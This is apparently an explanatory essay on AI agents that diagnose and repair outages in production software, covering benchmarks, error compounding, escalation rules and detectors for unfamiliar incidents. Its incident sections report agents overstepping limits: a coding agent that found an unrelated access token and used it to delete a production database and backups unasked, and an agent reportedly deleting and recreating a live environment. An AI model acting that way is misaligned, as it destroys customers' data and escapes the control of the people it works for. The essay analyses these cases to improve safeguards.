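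Much of the benefit of a stronger model is consistency. Bi and colleagues ran Luna and Sol three times each with Codex and the SQL agent. Luna solved 32 to 36 per cent of the cases in some runs but not in others. With Sol, this share fell to 7 or 8 per cent. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, so Luna could already solve most of what Sol solved, but not reliably. An operator normally gets one diagnosis, not the best of three, so the stronger model helps more than that small rise suggests. Luna's three runs with Codex scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent, so comparisons based on one run of a weak model can also mislead.

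Sol also investigated less. With the SQL agent, it made 8.9 model calls per case instead of 19.7 and queried 12 per cent of the components instead of 21. Its first answer was right in 14 to 18 per cent more of the cases, but it had looked at the component at fault in only two to five more cases per hundred, so most of the gain must have come from using the evidence better. This is encouraging because the agents in SREGym often ignored good evidence they had.

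More reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work for longer before it answers, helped much less. Raising it from medium to the maximum on Luna, or to the second-highest level on Sol, added 2 to 4 points but took 1.5 to 4 times as long. The agents read more telemetry, but this seldom changed their conclusions.

These scores come from tidy incidents. The faults are deliberate, and Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and kept 348 before choosing the 90. They rejected 69 because something else was disturbing the system before the fault or close to it, and 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. They also rejected most cases with several faults. This screening is sensible for comparing methods, but live incidents have these complications, and unrelated disturbances reduced correct diagnoses in SREGym. In RCAtlas, an agent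 also gets credit for naming the right component even if it misunderstands what went wrong there, and it doesn't have to repair anything.

RCAtlas also does not separate familiar failures from unfamiliar ones. Its datasets are public, and some have been since 2022, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of the incidents. Bi and colleagues made cheating harder by removing traces of the tools that had caused the faults and telling Codex not to try to identify the source of a case, but these precautions do not make the faults unfamiliar.

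### Unseen puzzles

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games built to be new to every model. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting and watching what changes.

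*Schema* (2026) sets out how the scoring works. Later levels of a game count for more, and an agent loses points for using more actions than people did. For a game with L levels of which the agent completes the first k, let S = 1 + 2 + … + L. With h the human number of actions on level l and a the agent's, the score is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + k) / S and (1/S) × Σ l × min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where the sum runs over the completed levels. Suppose a game has four levels and the agent completes three. At human speed it scores 6/10, or 60 per cent. If it needs twice as many actions as people, each level counts for only a quarter, and the score falls to 15 per cent.

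Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The organisers keep 55 semi-private games for their own tests and another 55 for a competition. On the semi-private games, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September with the standard harness. This harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

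The harness also mattered before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two memory features on its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Their paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), reports 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema.

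| Model and harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | Semi-private | about 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without Schema | Public | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Schema | Public | 95.35% |

The Schema figure is weaker evidence than the others. ARC Prize has not verified it, the games are public, and the group reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. Even after allowing generously for these weaknesses, the rise from 13 per cent is very large for a model whose training had not changed.

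Schema also prescribes a procedure, so RCAtlas's results don't mean that all procedures are bad. FoA's procedure determined which evidence the model would see, whereas Schema's requires the model to check its explanation against everything it has seen, without restricting what that explanation can be. An operations agent would probably benefit from the same requirement, since the check would catch cases where the agent had settled on the first plausible anomaly.

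### Pattern matching or reasoning

Astra's score revived an old dispute about whether language models reason about new situations or only match them to old ones. ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to follow, in a shorthand it made up for each game. This is hard to describe as recalling a stored answer. Even Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models of its surroundings. He thinks the key open question is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

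Other critics object to the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attribute the record scores to heavy optimisation of the set-up around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter against Sol's 7.8 per cent without it. That complaint is justified, but the headline goes too far, because the model and the harness both contributed. The adapter gives the model no information about the games and only preserves its earlier thinking. When OpenAI gave Sol similar features, its score tripled, but tripling even its better score of 13.33 per cent gives only about 40 per cent, far below Astra's score.

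The strict claim that these models can only match patterns therefore no longer holds. But a model that can work out an unfamiliar mechanism may still not try to during an incident, because a familiar explanation is available. This weaker claim matters more to operators. The puzzles offer few familiar explanations because they contain no error messages, low memory limits or old incident reports. In a production system, nearly every odd reading resembles something in the model's training data.

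Production systems differ from the puzzles in other ways too. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games are deterministic, closed and narrow in scope. The same action in the same position always has the same result, whereas the effect of restarting a service depends on traffic, queues and whatever else is failing. The standard harness provides everything an agent needs to solve a game, but an incident's crucial trace may be missing. A game also stays unchanged until the next move, and a wasted move loses a few points instead of a customer's order. The game confirms when an agent has completed a level, but a wrong diagnosis may go uncorrected, particularly if the symptoms happen to fade.

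RCAtlas offers a rough check on whether skill at puzzles carries over to diagnosis. Astra, with Codex and a high reasoning setting, gave the root cause as its first answer in 86.7 per cent of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol managed 87.0 per cent at medium effort, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a far cheaper model, 85.6 per cent. All three may be close to the highest score the data allow, because some cases contain almost no trace of the fault. Still, these figures do not suggest that near-perfect play on new puzzles makes a model better at diagnosis than cheaper models, although Astra did lead clearly in the one-shot harness.

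### What a stronger model leaves unsolved

Some errors persist because the model lacks information about the specific system. Huang and colleagues describe a general agent investigating a delay in a telecoms system. The agent found the right few minutes but blamed a host whose network-error counter had made the largest jump. The true cause was a container whose processor use had risen modestly from almost nothing. An engineer who knew the system would have discounted the counter because it is always erratic under load. A model could learn this from enough fault-free telemetry, which the profiles built by Lee and colleagues provide, but greater general ability does not supply this knowledge.

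Agents also still blame the place where the symptom appears. When the fault in RCAtlas lay in a machine, the agents mentioned the right machine in 85 to 90 per cent of runs, yet mostly blamed a program running on it. With the mid-tier models, Codex was right in 63.6 per cent of these cases, compared with 81.4 per cent when the fault was in a service. RCAtlas has only 11 such machine cases, but agents made the same error with SREGym's damaged disk.

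The models are changing faster than the tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports gains over its predecessor in professional work but gives no results on incidents. RCAtlas included neither that model nor its rival, Claude Fable 5.2. The sharp drop in performance on new kinds of failure in SREGym was measured on models older than any that Bi and colleagues used. Stronger models diagnose clean, recorded faults more accurately and much more consistently. Their effect on the gap between familiar and unfamiliar failures remains untested, as does their effect on agents such as FoA, which Bi and colleagues ran only on the three mid-tier models.

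## How a wrong action changes the incident

The agents in RCAtlas worked on recordings, so a wrong answer only lowered their score, but an agent with write authority changes the system it is investigating. Suppose the agent in the payment incident blames the database and restarts it. The restart empties the database's cache, which slows queries and makes the checkout service retry even more often. The telemetry now shows two problems, one of which the agent created. An action can also remove evidence. Restarting the payment service would clear the memory that could have pointed to the unlimited cache.

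An agent's wrong action can turn a familiar incident into an unfamiliar one, and the agent then has to continue from there. Its records mostly describe states that competent engineers passed through on the way to a repair. Few are likely to show a retry storm in which somebody has just restarted the wrong database.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert. Machine learning usually assumes that the cases a program meets do not depend on its earlier answers, but an imitator's actions determine which cases it meets next. A program trained to copy a careful driver has few examples of driving at the edge of the road, so if it drifts there, it may fail to steer back.

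The result follows from a short argument. Suppose a task takes T steps, and we score the imitator by the number of steps it gets wrong. Let ε be its error rate, averaged over the T steps and measured in the situations the expert reaches. Until its first error, the imitator stays in those situations, so ε describes its error rate well. After that error, it may be in a situation the expert never reached, where its training guarantees nothing. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong.

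The damage is greatest if the errors come at the start. An average rate of ε over T steps allows an error chance of εT at the first step, provided the later steps have none. An error there costs all T steps, so the expected cost, beyond whatever the expert would have incurred, can be as high as

εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.02 and T = 20, the imitator has a 40 per cent chance of going wrong at the first step. If it does, it fails at all 20 steps, so the average is 8 failed steps. If each error affected only the step on which it occurred, the average would be εT, or 0.4.

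The figure of 8 is an upper bound. If the imitator has a 2 per cent chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers, it makes an average of 3.7 errors over 20 steps. Long tasks are still disproportionately risky, since doubling the length to 40 steps more than triples the average, to 12.8.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It trains the imitator on situations that the imitator itself reaches. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the procedure, which repeats four steps:

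1. The imitator and the expert share control of the task, so some of the situations that arise result from the imitator's mistakes.
2. The expert shows the right action for each of these situations.
3. The trainer adds the answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. The imitator trains on the whole collection.

The expected cost can then grow roughly with εT, because the imitator has learned to recover from its own mistakes. But the figure of 0.4 holds only if its error rate is also 2 per cent in these harder situations and recovery is possible. If the first wrong step deletes the only copy of a database, the imitator can't recover, however much it has practised.

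Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. To train an operations agent this way, engineers would have to say what they would do in the many broken states the agent produces. They could hardly do this on a live service, so the method needs a realistic test system.

### What carries over to language models

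Part of this analysis fits operations agents well, because their actions change what they see next and runbooks mostly describe repairs that go to plan. A wrong diagnosis also comes early, when, by the argument above, an error does the most damage. Clark and colleagues found that after a wrong diagnosis, agents in SREGym tended to read later evidence as support for the cause they had written down.

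Other assumptions make the formula too pessimistic for agents built on language models. Such an agent can use general knowledge of how software fails to reason about a state that no engineer has recorded. It can also detect that a repair has not worked and try something else or escalate, whereas the imitator in the worst case keeps failing until the end. But the formula underestimates the harm of some actions, because it caps the loss from any step at 1, and deleting a customer's database can be worse than a thousand useless restarts.

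The ability to recover makes a large difference. Suppose an agent goes wrong with a chance of 2 per cent at each step, as before, but after every wrong step has some chance of being back on course at the next one. Over 20 steps, the averages are:

| Chance of recovery at each step | Expected costly steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.4 |

An operator can therefore gain a lot by improving recovery, even if the agent makes its first mistake just as often.

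### Repair after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym offers some evidence on how often agents recover, because Clark and colleagues report the success of repairs separately for correct and wrong diagnoses.

| Agent and model | After a correct diagnosis: no noise / noise | After a wrong diagnosis: no noise / noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2% / 77.0% | 61.5% / 44.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% / 69.9% | 21.7% / 24.6% |
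| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% / 85.8% | 54.1% / 60.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.2% / 77.5% | 34.6% / 39.1% |

Agents can still repair a system after a wrong diagnosis, contrary to the worst case for an imitator, but their success rate was 25 to 46 percentage points lower than after a correct one. Clark and colleagues conclude that a correct diagnosis helps guide the repair. It probably does, but the gap overstates the benefit if some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. A missing setting, for example, is easier to identify and fix than a damaged disk. To isolate the effect of the diagnosis, researchers would have to give agents correct or incorrect diagnoses at random for the same problems.

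Agents repaired failures they had misdiagnosed in two main ways, one of which was to recognise a symptom and apply the usual remedy without understanding the cause. Restarts are the obvious example, and the command that restarts services accounted for 29 to 40 per cent of the changes Claude Code and Codex made. In some metastable problems, agents corrected the bad setting and restarted the affected services without noticing the resource limit that had made those services vulnerable. The restart cleared the accumulated traffic, and the service recovered. Pattern matching can therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis and still produce a working repair, but the service may remain vulnerable if nobody raises the limit.

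The other way to recover from a wrong diagnosis was to keep trying. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also inspected the system 66 times during repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a correct one. With noise, the difference in attempts almost disappeared (1.61 and 1.55), and the success rate after a wrong diagnosis fell by 17 points. Even without noise, the weaker Kimi model hardly retried more after a wrong diagnosis, and it usually failed. Retrying therefore seems to account for much of the recovery, but this isn't proven because noise also makes each attempt harder.

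Retrying works only if the agent drops its first explanation. In the memory-reclaiming problem described earlier, the agent blamed a network rule that didn't exist, then proposed repairs to that rule. Restarting the affected programs could have ended the loop, but the agent never did this.

Going by the overall scores, between 16 per cent (Codex) and 32 per cent (STRATUS with Kimi) of the successful repairs without noise followed a wrong diagnosis. If a company takes recovery as proof that the diagnosis was correct, it will store some false explanations, which its agent will read during the next incident.

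### Undoing a failed repair

STRATUS can reverse a failed repair before trying again, so it retries from a safer starting point than most agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, describes how STRATUS works. Separate agents detect, diagnose and repair a problem in fixed stages, and the system can return to a safe state if a repair fails. On AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. Clark and colleagues credit the ability to reverse failed repairs for the high repair rate of STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, although they did not test the same agent without it.

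Undoing a mistake returns the system to a state the agent has already seen. If STRATUS raises a memory limit and the shopping cart still fails, it can restore the old limit and test another hypothesis. Without the undo, each failed attempt would leave another change in the system, making it harder for the agent to tell the original fault from the effects of its own changes.

The method works only if the agent can reverse its actions. An agent can easily restore a setting if it saved the old value, but it can't recreate a deleted data volume without a copy, and a rollback can't recover orders that customers abandoned during a restart.

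Some actions look reversible, but their effects persist after the action is undone. The metastable service in the earlier example stayed down after its capacity returned. An agent could cause the same failure by taking machines out of use to inspect them, and the service would then stay down even after the agent put them back.

An undo also depends on the check that triggers it. In the payment incident, for example, a check that measured only memory use would count a restart as a repair and would not trigger an undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures recovery separately from task ability, warns that good scores with one injected fault do not guarantee resilience when failures cascade.

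Evidence from production is thinner. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a survey, cites one operations agent, DualLane, whose developers report 7.1 per cent agent-induced errors after more than a year of use. But every production report in the survey comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results. Public accounts of individual outages describe in more detail how automated actions cause harm, but none is a controlled test of distribution shift, because excess permissions or missing confirmations could have caused the same damage in a familiar situation.

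### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one region. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an AI tool had caused the failure. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of that report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

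Amazon disputed this in a public statement the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also stressed that the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the statement that Kiro deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

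Amazon employees also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In another reply, which The Decoder quotes, the company said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad. Amazon said the engineer had more access than expected, and the newspaper's sources said AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The sources added that neither change needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default. The published accounts do not establish whether the engineer had switched this off or had approved the deletion. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to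 production.

"User error" is therefore an incomplete explanation, even if everything in Amazon's statement is true. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Deleting and recreating an environment is a routine fix in testing, and Kiro may have used it in an unfamiliar setting where the consequences were very different. But neither account describes the original problem in enough detail to tell. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion in either case.

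### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

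The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent found an access token unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

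Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees with Crane about how the deletion happened. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion request that a program sent directly to Railway took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests too.

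The data loss turned out to be temporary. At first, Crane believed that the latest usable backup was three months old, and rental companies could not see recent bookings. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial restoration with large gaps. But Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab writes that the company recovered all of the customer's data. Tom's Hardware likewise describes the restoration as apparently complete. The backups had looked unavailable because the deletion also removed them from the dashboard.

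Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane answered that the agent had found the token rather than been given it. Both descriptions can be true, because in practice an agent's permissions include any credentials it can find.

Eleven days earlier, a person had used the same command with similar results. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban describes trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one with the production data. Railway's staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The poster had meant to delete a volume, whereas nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. The lack of a delay explains why one request could do so much damage, but the agent decided to send that request.

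Mismatched credentials are among the most common problems in software, so this kind of incident was familiar. But the agent apparently lacked information about which environments in this system used the volume. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had not read Railway's documentation. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible account of an action without having access to the process that produced it.

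Abdelwahab also claims that agents tend to continue after a mistake and sometimes make it worse while trying to fix it. He gives no figures. The PocketOS incident is a poor example of compounding error because a single request did all the damage. A delay on deletions would have helped much more than better recovery skills.

Railway's ability to restore the data also depended on how the agent deleted it. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for a similar recovery. Railway's staff replied that the two cases were very different, because Railway keeps a snapshot when somebody deletes a whole volume. An operator therefore can't assume that every deletion is reversible, and has to check each way an agent could delete data.

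### Conventional automation at AWS, October 2025

The largest of these outages involved conventional automation, not an AI agent. It began with DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the outage from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, failed or slowed down.

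Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to two programs that maintain DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. The Planner monitors the system and draws up plans for the entries, and the Enactor applies them. The system contained a latent race condition, a bug that appears only when steps finish in a certain order.

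Each program could be doing its own job and still produce a bad result, much like the safeguards that undermine each other in metastable failures. The trouble also outlasted the first fault. DynamoDB's own errors ended at 2:40 am, but the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out computing capacity, and to the service that distributes network traffic. AWS records connection errors in the traffic service from 5:30 am until 2:09 pm.

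Unfamiliarity explains more of this failure than it does in the Kiro or PocketOS cases, because engineers have no past incidents to learn from until a hidden bug first causes a failure. Excess permission explains less, because the Enactor needed authority to change DNS entries to do its job, and no person could confirm every change to hundreds of thousands of them. Narrower permissions or a confirmation prompt might well have prevented the deletions by Kiro and Cursor, but would have helped little here. Fixed rules with write authority were enough to cause the damage without a language model. An agent that chooses its own actions adds more possible sequences for engineers to test, and those who take over may have to work against changes it is still making.

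### Advice from an old wiki

A less well-documented episode is closer to the problem of old lessons that mislead because conditions have changed. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links the trouble to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that even its cause was "unrelated to AI". The company again blamed a user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. Fortune also cites a CNBC report that an internal Amazon document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages.

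If the account of the wiki is right, the agent relied on an outdated description of the system. Its advice also contributed to an outage, which can happen even when an agent has no write authority.

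## Whether an agent can tell that an incident is unfamiliar

An agent that finds instructions on an old wiki can stop and call a person instead of following them, but only if it has some sign that the instructions no longer fit the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a person. SREGym and RCAtlas reward only answers. An agent that declined to name a cause would score no better than one that confidently named the wrong service, so developers who tune agents on these scores have a reason to let them guess.

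### When escalating is cheaper than acting

Statisticians call declining to answer abstention. For an operations agent, it usually means escalating. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gives the point at which abstaining becomes the cheaper choice. Let p be the probability that the agent's best diagnosis is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis, and E the cost of escalating. If acting on a correct diagnosis costs nothing, the agent should act when

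(1 − p) × W < E, or equivalently p > 1 − E/W

Suppose an escalation takes one hour of an engineer's time and a wrong repair wastes ten. The agent should act only if it is more than 90 per cent sure the repair is right. The threshold rises to 99.9 per cent for a deletion that would take 1,000 hours to put right, and falls to 50 per cent for a restart that wastes two hours at worst.

The rule minimises the average time lost if p is correct, but the agent can only estimate p from past incidents. After the invented company's migration, the agent with the old priors is still 94.7 per cent confident that the database is the cause, but it is right only 57.1 per cent of the time. It therefore acts and loses an average of more than four hours per incident, when escalating would have lost one. A higher threshold would not solve this, because the agent is equally confident before and after the migration,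 so any threshold that stops it now would also have stopped it when it was nearly always right.

In a retry storm, the damage grows until someone acts, so escalating after half an hour of fruitless investigation allows more damage than escalating early. Pan and colleagues list late escalation among the ways an agent's control loop can fail.

### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar incident

#### Low confidence

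The simplest detector is the agent's own confidence. The agent gives each candidate cause a probability, and the harness escalates if the highest is below a threshold. This works when the evidence is evenly balanced between familiar causes.

An agent that judges familiarity by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of causes can miss an unfamiliar incident that resembles one listed cause more than the others, because the probabilities only compare the listed causes with each other. Suppose readings like today's appear in 1 in 1,000 database faults and 1 in 100,000 network faults, and the two faults are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives a database fault a probability of 99 per cent. A database fault explains the readings a hundred times better than a network fault does, but it may still explain them very poorly. A language model can give a lower figure to allow for causes missing from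 its list, but the method doesn't require it to consider them.

#### Distance from past cases

A second detector compares the telemetry with the company's records:

1. The harness turns the telemetry of each incident into a list of numbers, scaled so that 1 is a typical fluctuation.
2. It finds the past incident that is closest to the new one.
3. It compares this distance with a cut-off, chosen so that 95 per cent of past incidents are at least that close to another past incident.
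4. It escalates if the new incident is further away.

This can catch the badly explained readings in the last example, but it misses a new cause that produces familiar symptoms. The metastable failure at Twitter would probably have looked familiar, since heavy memory use and long pauses are common in ordinary memory leaks.

A single decisive reading can also be lost among many ordinary ones. Suppose the harness measures how far each of 1,000 independent metrics is from its usual value, in units of that metric's usual fluctuation, and adds up the squares. The total is normally about 1,000 and typically varies by about 45. A metric that deviates by six times its usual fluctuation adds only about 35, which is less than that typical variation, although an engineer looking at the metric would notice it at once. Conversely, a renamed metric or a busy sale can change the telemetry a lot without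 any new kind of fault.

#### Disagreement between runs or models

The harness can also run the diagnosis several times, with the same model or different ones, and escalate if the answers differ. An agent that is guessing will often give a different answer on the next run.

This detector misses errors that all the runs share. If three agents are each wrong in 20 per cent of incidents and their errors are independent, all three are wrong at once in 0.8 per cent of incidents. If they always fail on the same incidents, all three are wrong in 20 per cent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates would underestimate how often they all fail. Using different models may help, but the agents in SREGym ran on three models and all tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In RCAtlas, GPT-6.1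 Sol's results also varied less from run to run than the weaker Luna's, which is good for accuracy but may leave less disagreement to detect when the model is wrong.

#### Failed predictions

A diagnosis implies predictions about what the next query or repair should show, and an agent can test them:

1. Before each query, the agent writes down what it expects to see if its diagnosis is right, and what it would see otherwise.
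2. The harness runs the query and compares the result with the prediction.
3. If the prediction fails, the agent lowers its confidence and looks for other causes.
4. If no listed cause predicts the results, it escalates.

The SQL agent in RCAtlas did something similar when it checked whether requests to the inventory service had really stopped before blaming that service.

Suppose a query gives a certain result in 90 per cent of database faults and 10 per cent of network faults. An agent that starts out 94.7 per cent sure that the database is at fault drops to 67 per cent if the result does not appear, which is low enough to stop it from acting. If the result does appear, its confidence rises to 99.4 per cent, but the true figure after the migration is 92.3 per cent. This one test therefore removes most of the error that came from the old priors.

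Testing is probably the best of the four methods for recognizing unfamiliar incidents, because it adds new evidence instead of comparing the incident with old ones. But it can't distinguish an unfamiliar cause from a familiar one if both would produce the same result. In the payment incident, checking that memory falls after a restart reveals little, because it would fall with almost any memory problem. Checking that memory is still low an hour later is a better test, because it fails if the cache refills. When an agent uses a repair as a test, it also changes the system before it knows the result, so the repair has to be one it can undo.

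The harness should store each prediction before the query runs. Otherwise, the agent can reinterpret the result to fit a diagnosis it has already given, as agents in SREGym tended to do.

| Detector | Unfamiliar incidents it misses | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Those that resemble one familiar cause more than the rest | A familiar fault with balanced evidence |
| Distance from past cases | A new cause with old symptoms, or one odd reading among thousands | A renamed metric or unusual traffic |
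| Disagreement | Those on which every run makes the same mistake | Two names for the same fault |
| Failed predictions | Those that share the predictions of a familiar cause | Missing or delayed telemetry |

### Why no detector works everywhere

A company that trains a detector on its records can show it only familiar incidents. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether a program can learto recognise inputs from classes that were unknown during training. They used the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a task is learnable if a program that sees enough examples will, with high probability, come close to the best possible result. They found a condition that such detection must meet to be learnable and proved that it does not hold in several settings, so no method can learn to detect unknown classes reliably in those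 settings.

To see roughly why such limits exist, suppose a company has never recorded an incident with both high memory use and low traffic. Future incidents like this could come from a new caching fault, or they could be ordinary memory leaks that happen to occur at night. The company's records are the same in both cases, so a detector trained on them has to treat the new incidents the same way, and it is wrong in one of the cases. More records without such incidents would not help.

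Detectors can still be useful despite this result. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), a longer version of the work, points out that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and it offers theoretical support for several established detection methods. An operator who uses a detector therefore assumes something about how unfamiliar incidents will differ from old ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a particular service, but the detector's good record on past incidents can't establish it.

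In the example, an agent might still be able to tell which of the two futures is coming by looking at what is filling the memory, if someone has given it access to that information.

### A list of causes with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the agent's uncertainty a more exact meaning. The agent produces a list of possible causes, and the method guarantees how often the true cause will be on it, even if the agent's stated probabilities are unreliable. To aim for 90 per cent, the operator proceeds like this:

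1. Set aside 99 past incidents with confirmed causes that the agent did not learn from.
2. Have the agent diagnose each one. Its score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause, so a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new incident, list every cause whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15 per cent.

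If the agent gives the database a 70 per cent probability of being the cause, the network 20 per cent and an expired certificate 10 per cent, the list contains the database and the network. The operator could let the agent act only when the list has a single entry, and otherwise have it investigate further or escalate.

The guarantee requires that the new incident come from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90 per cent. With n past incidents and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

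The argument requires incidents to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new retry policy breaks this condition because incidents after the change differ from those before it. A single fault that causes five incidents in one night also breaks it. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that exchangeability often fails when data arrive over time.

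Even when the guarantee holds, it holds on average across all incidents and may not hold for the unfamiliar ones. In 1,000 incidents, a 90 per cent guarantee allows about 100 misses. If 50 are unfamiliar, the lists can omit the true cause in all 50 and still meet the target. The guarantee also does not apply separately to lists that name a single cause. If 400 of the 1,000 lists do so and all 100 misses are among them, an agent that acts on those lists will be wrong one time in four.

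### A guarantee for a changing system

*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the need for exchangeable incidents. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, treat the shift as a problem of continually re-estimating one number. That number is the working miss rate, α_t, from which the method sets the cut-off for incident t. After each incident, the method adjusts it:

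α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here α is the target, miss_t is 1 if the true cause was not on the list and 0 if it was, and γ sets how quickly the method reacts. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next list longer, and a hit raises α_t slightly, which makes the next list shorter.

With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. If α_t falls below zero, the list includes every possible cause, so the next incident can't be a miss. This means that α_t can never fall below −γ, and adding up all the changes over T incidents gives a limit:

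number of misses ≤ αT + (α₁ + γ) / γ

If α_t starts at 0.1, the last term is 3, so the agent can miss at most 13 causes in the first 100 incidents and 103 in the first 1,000, however the system changes.

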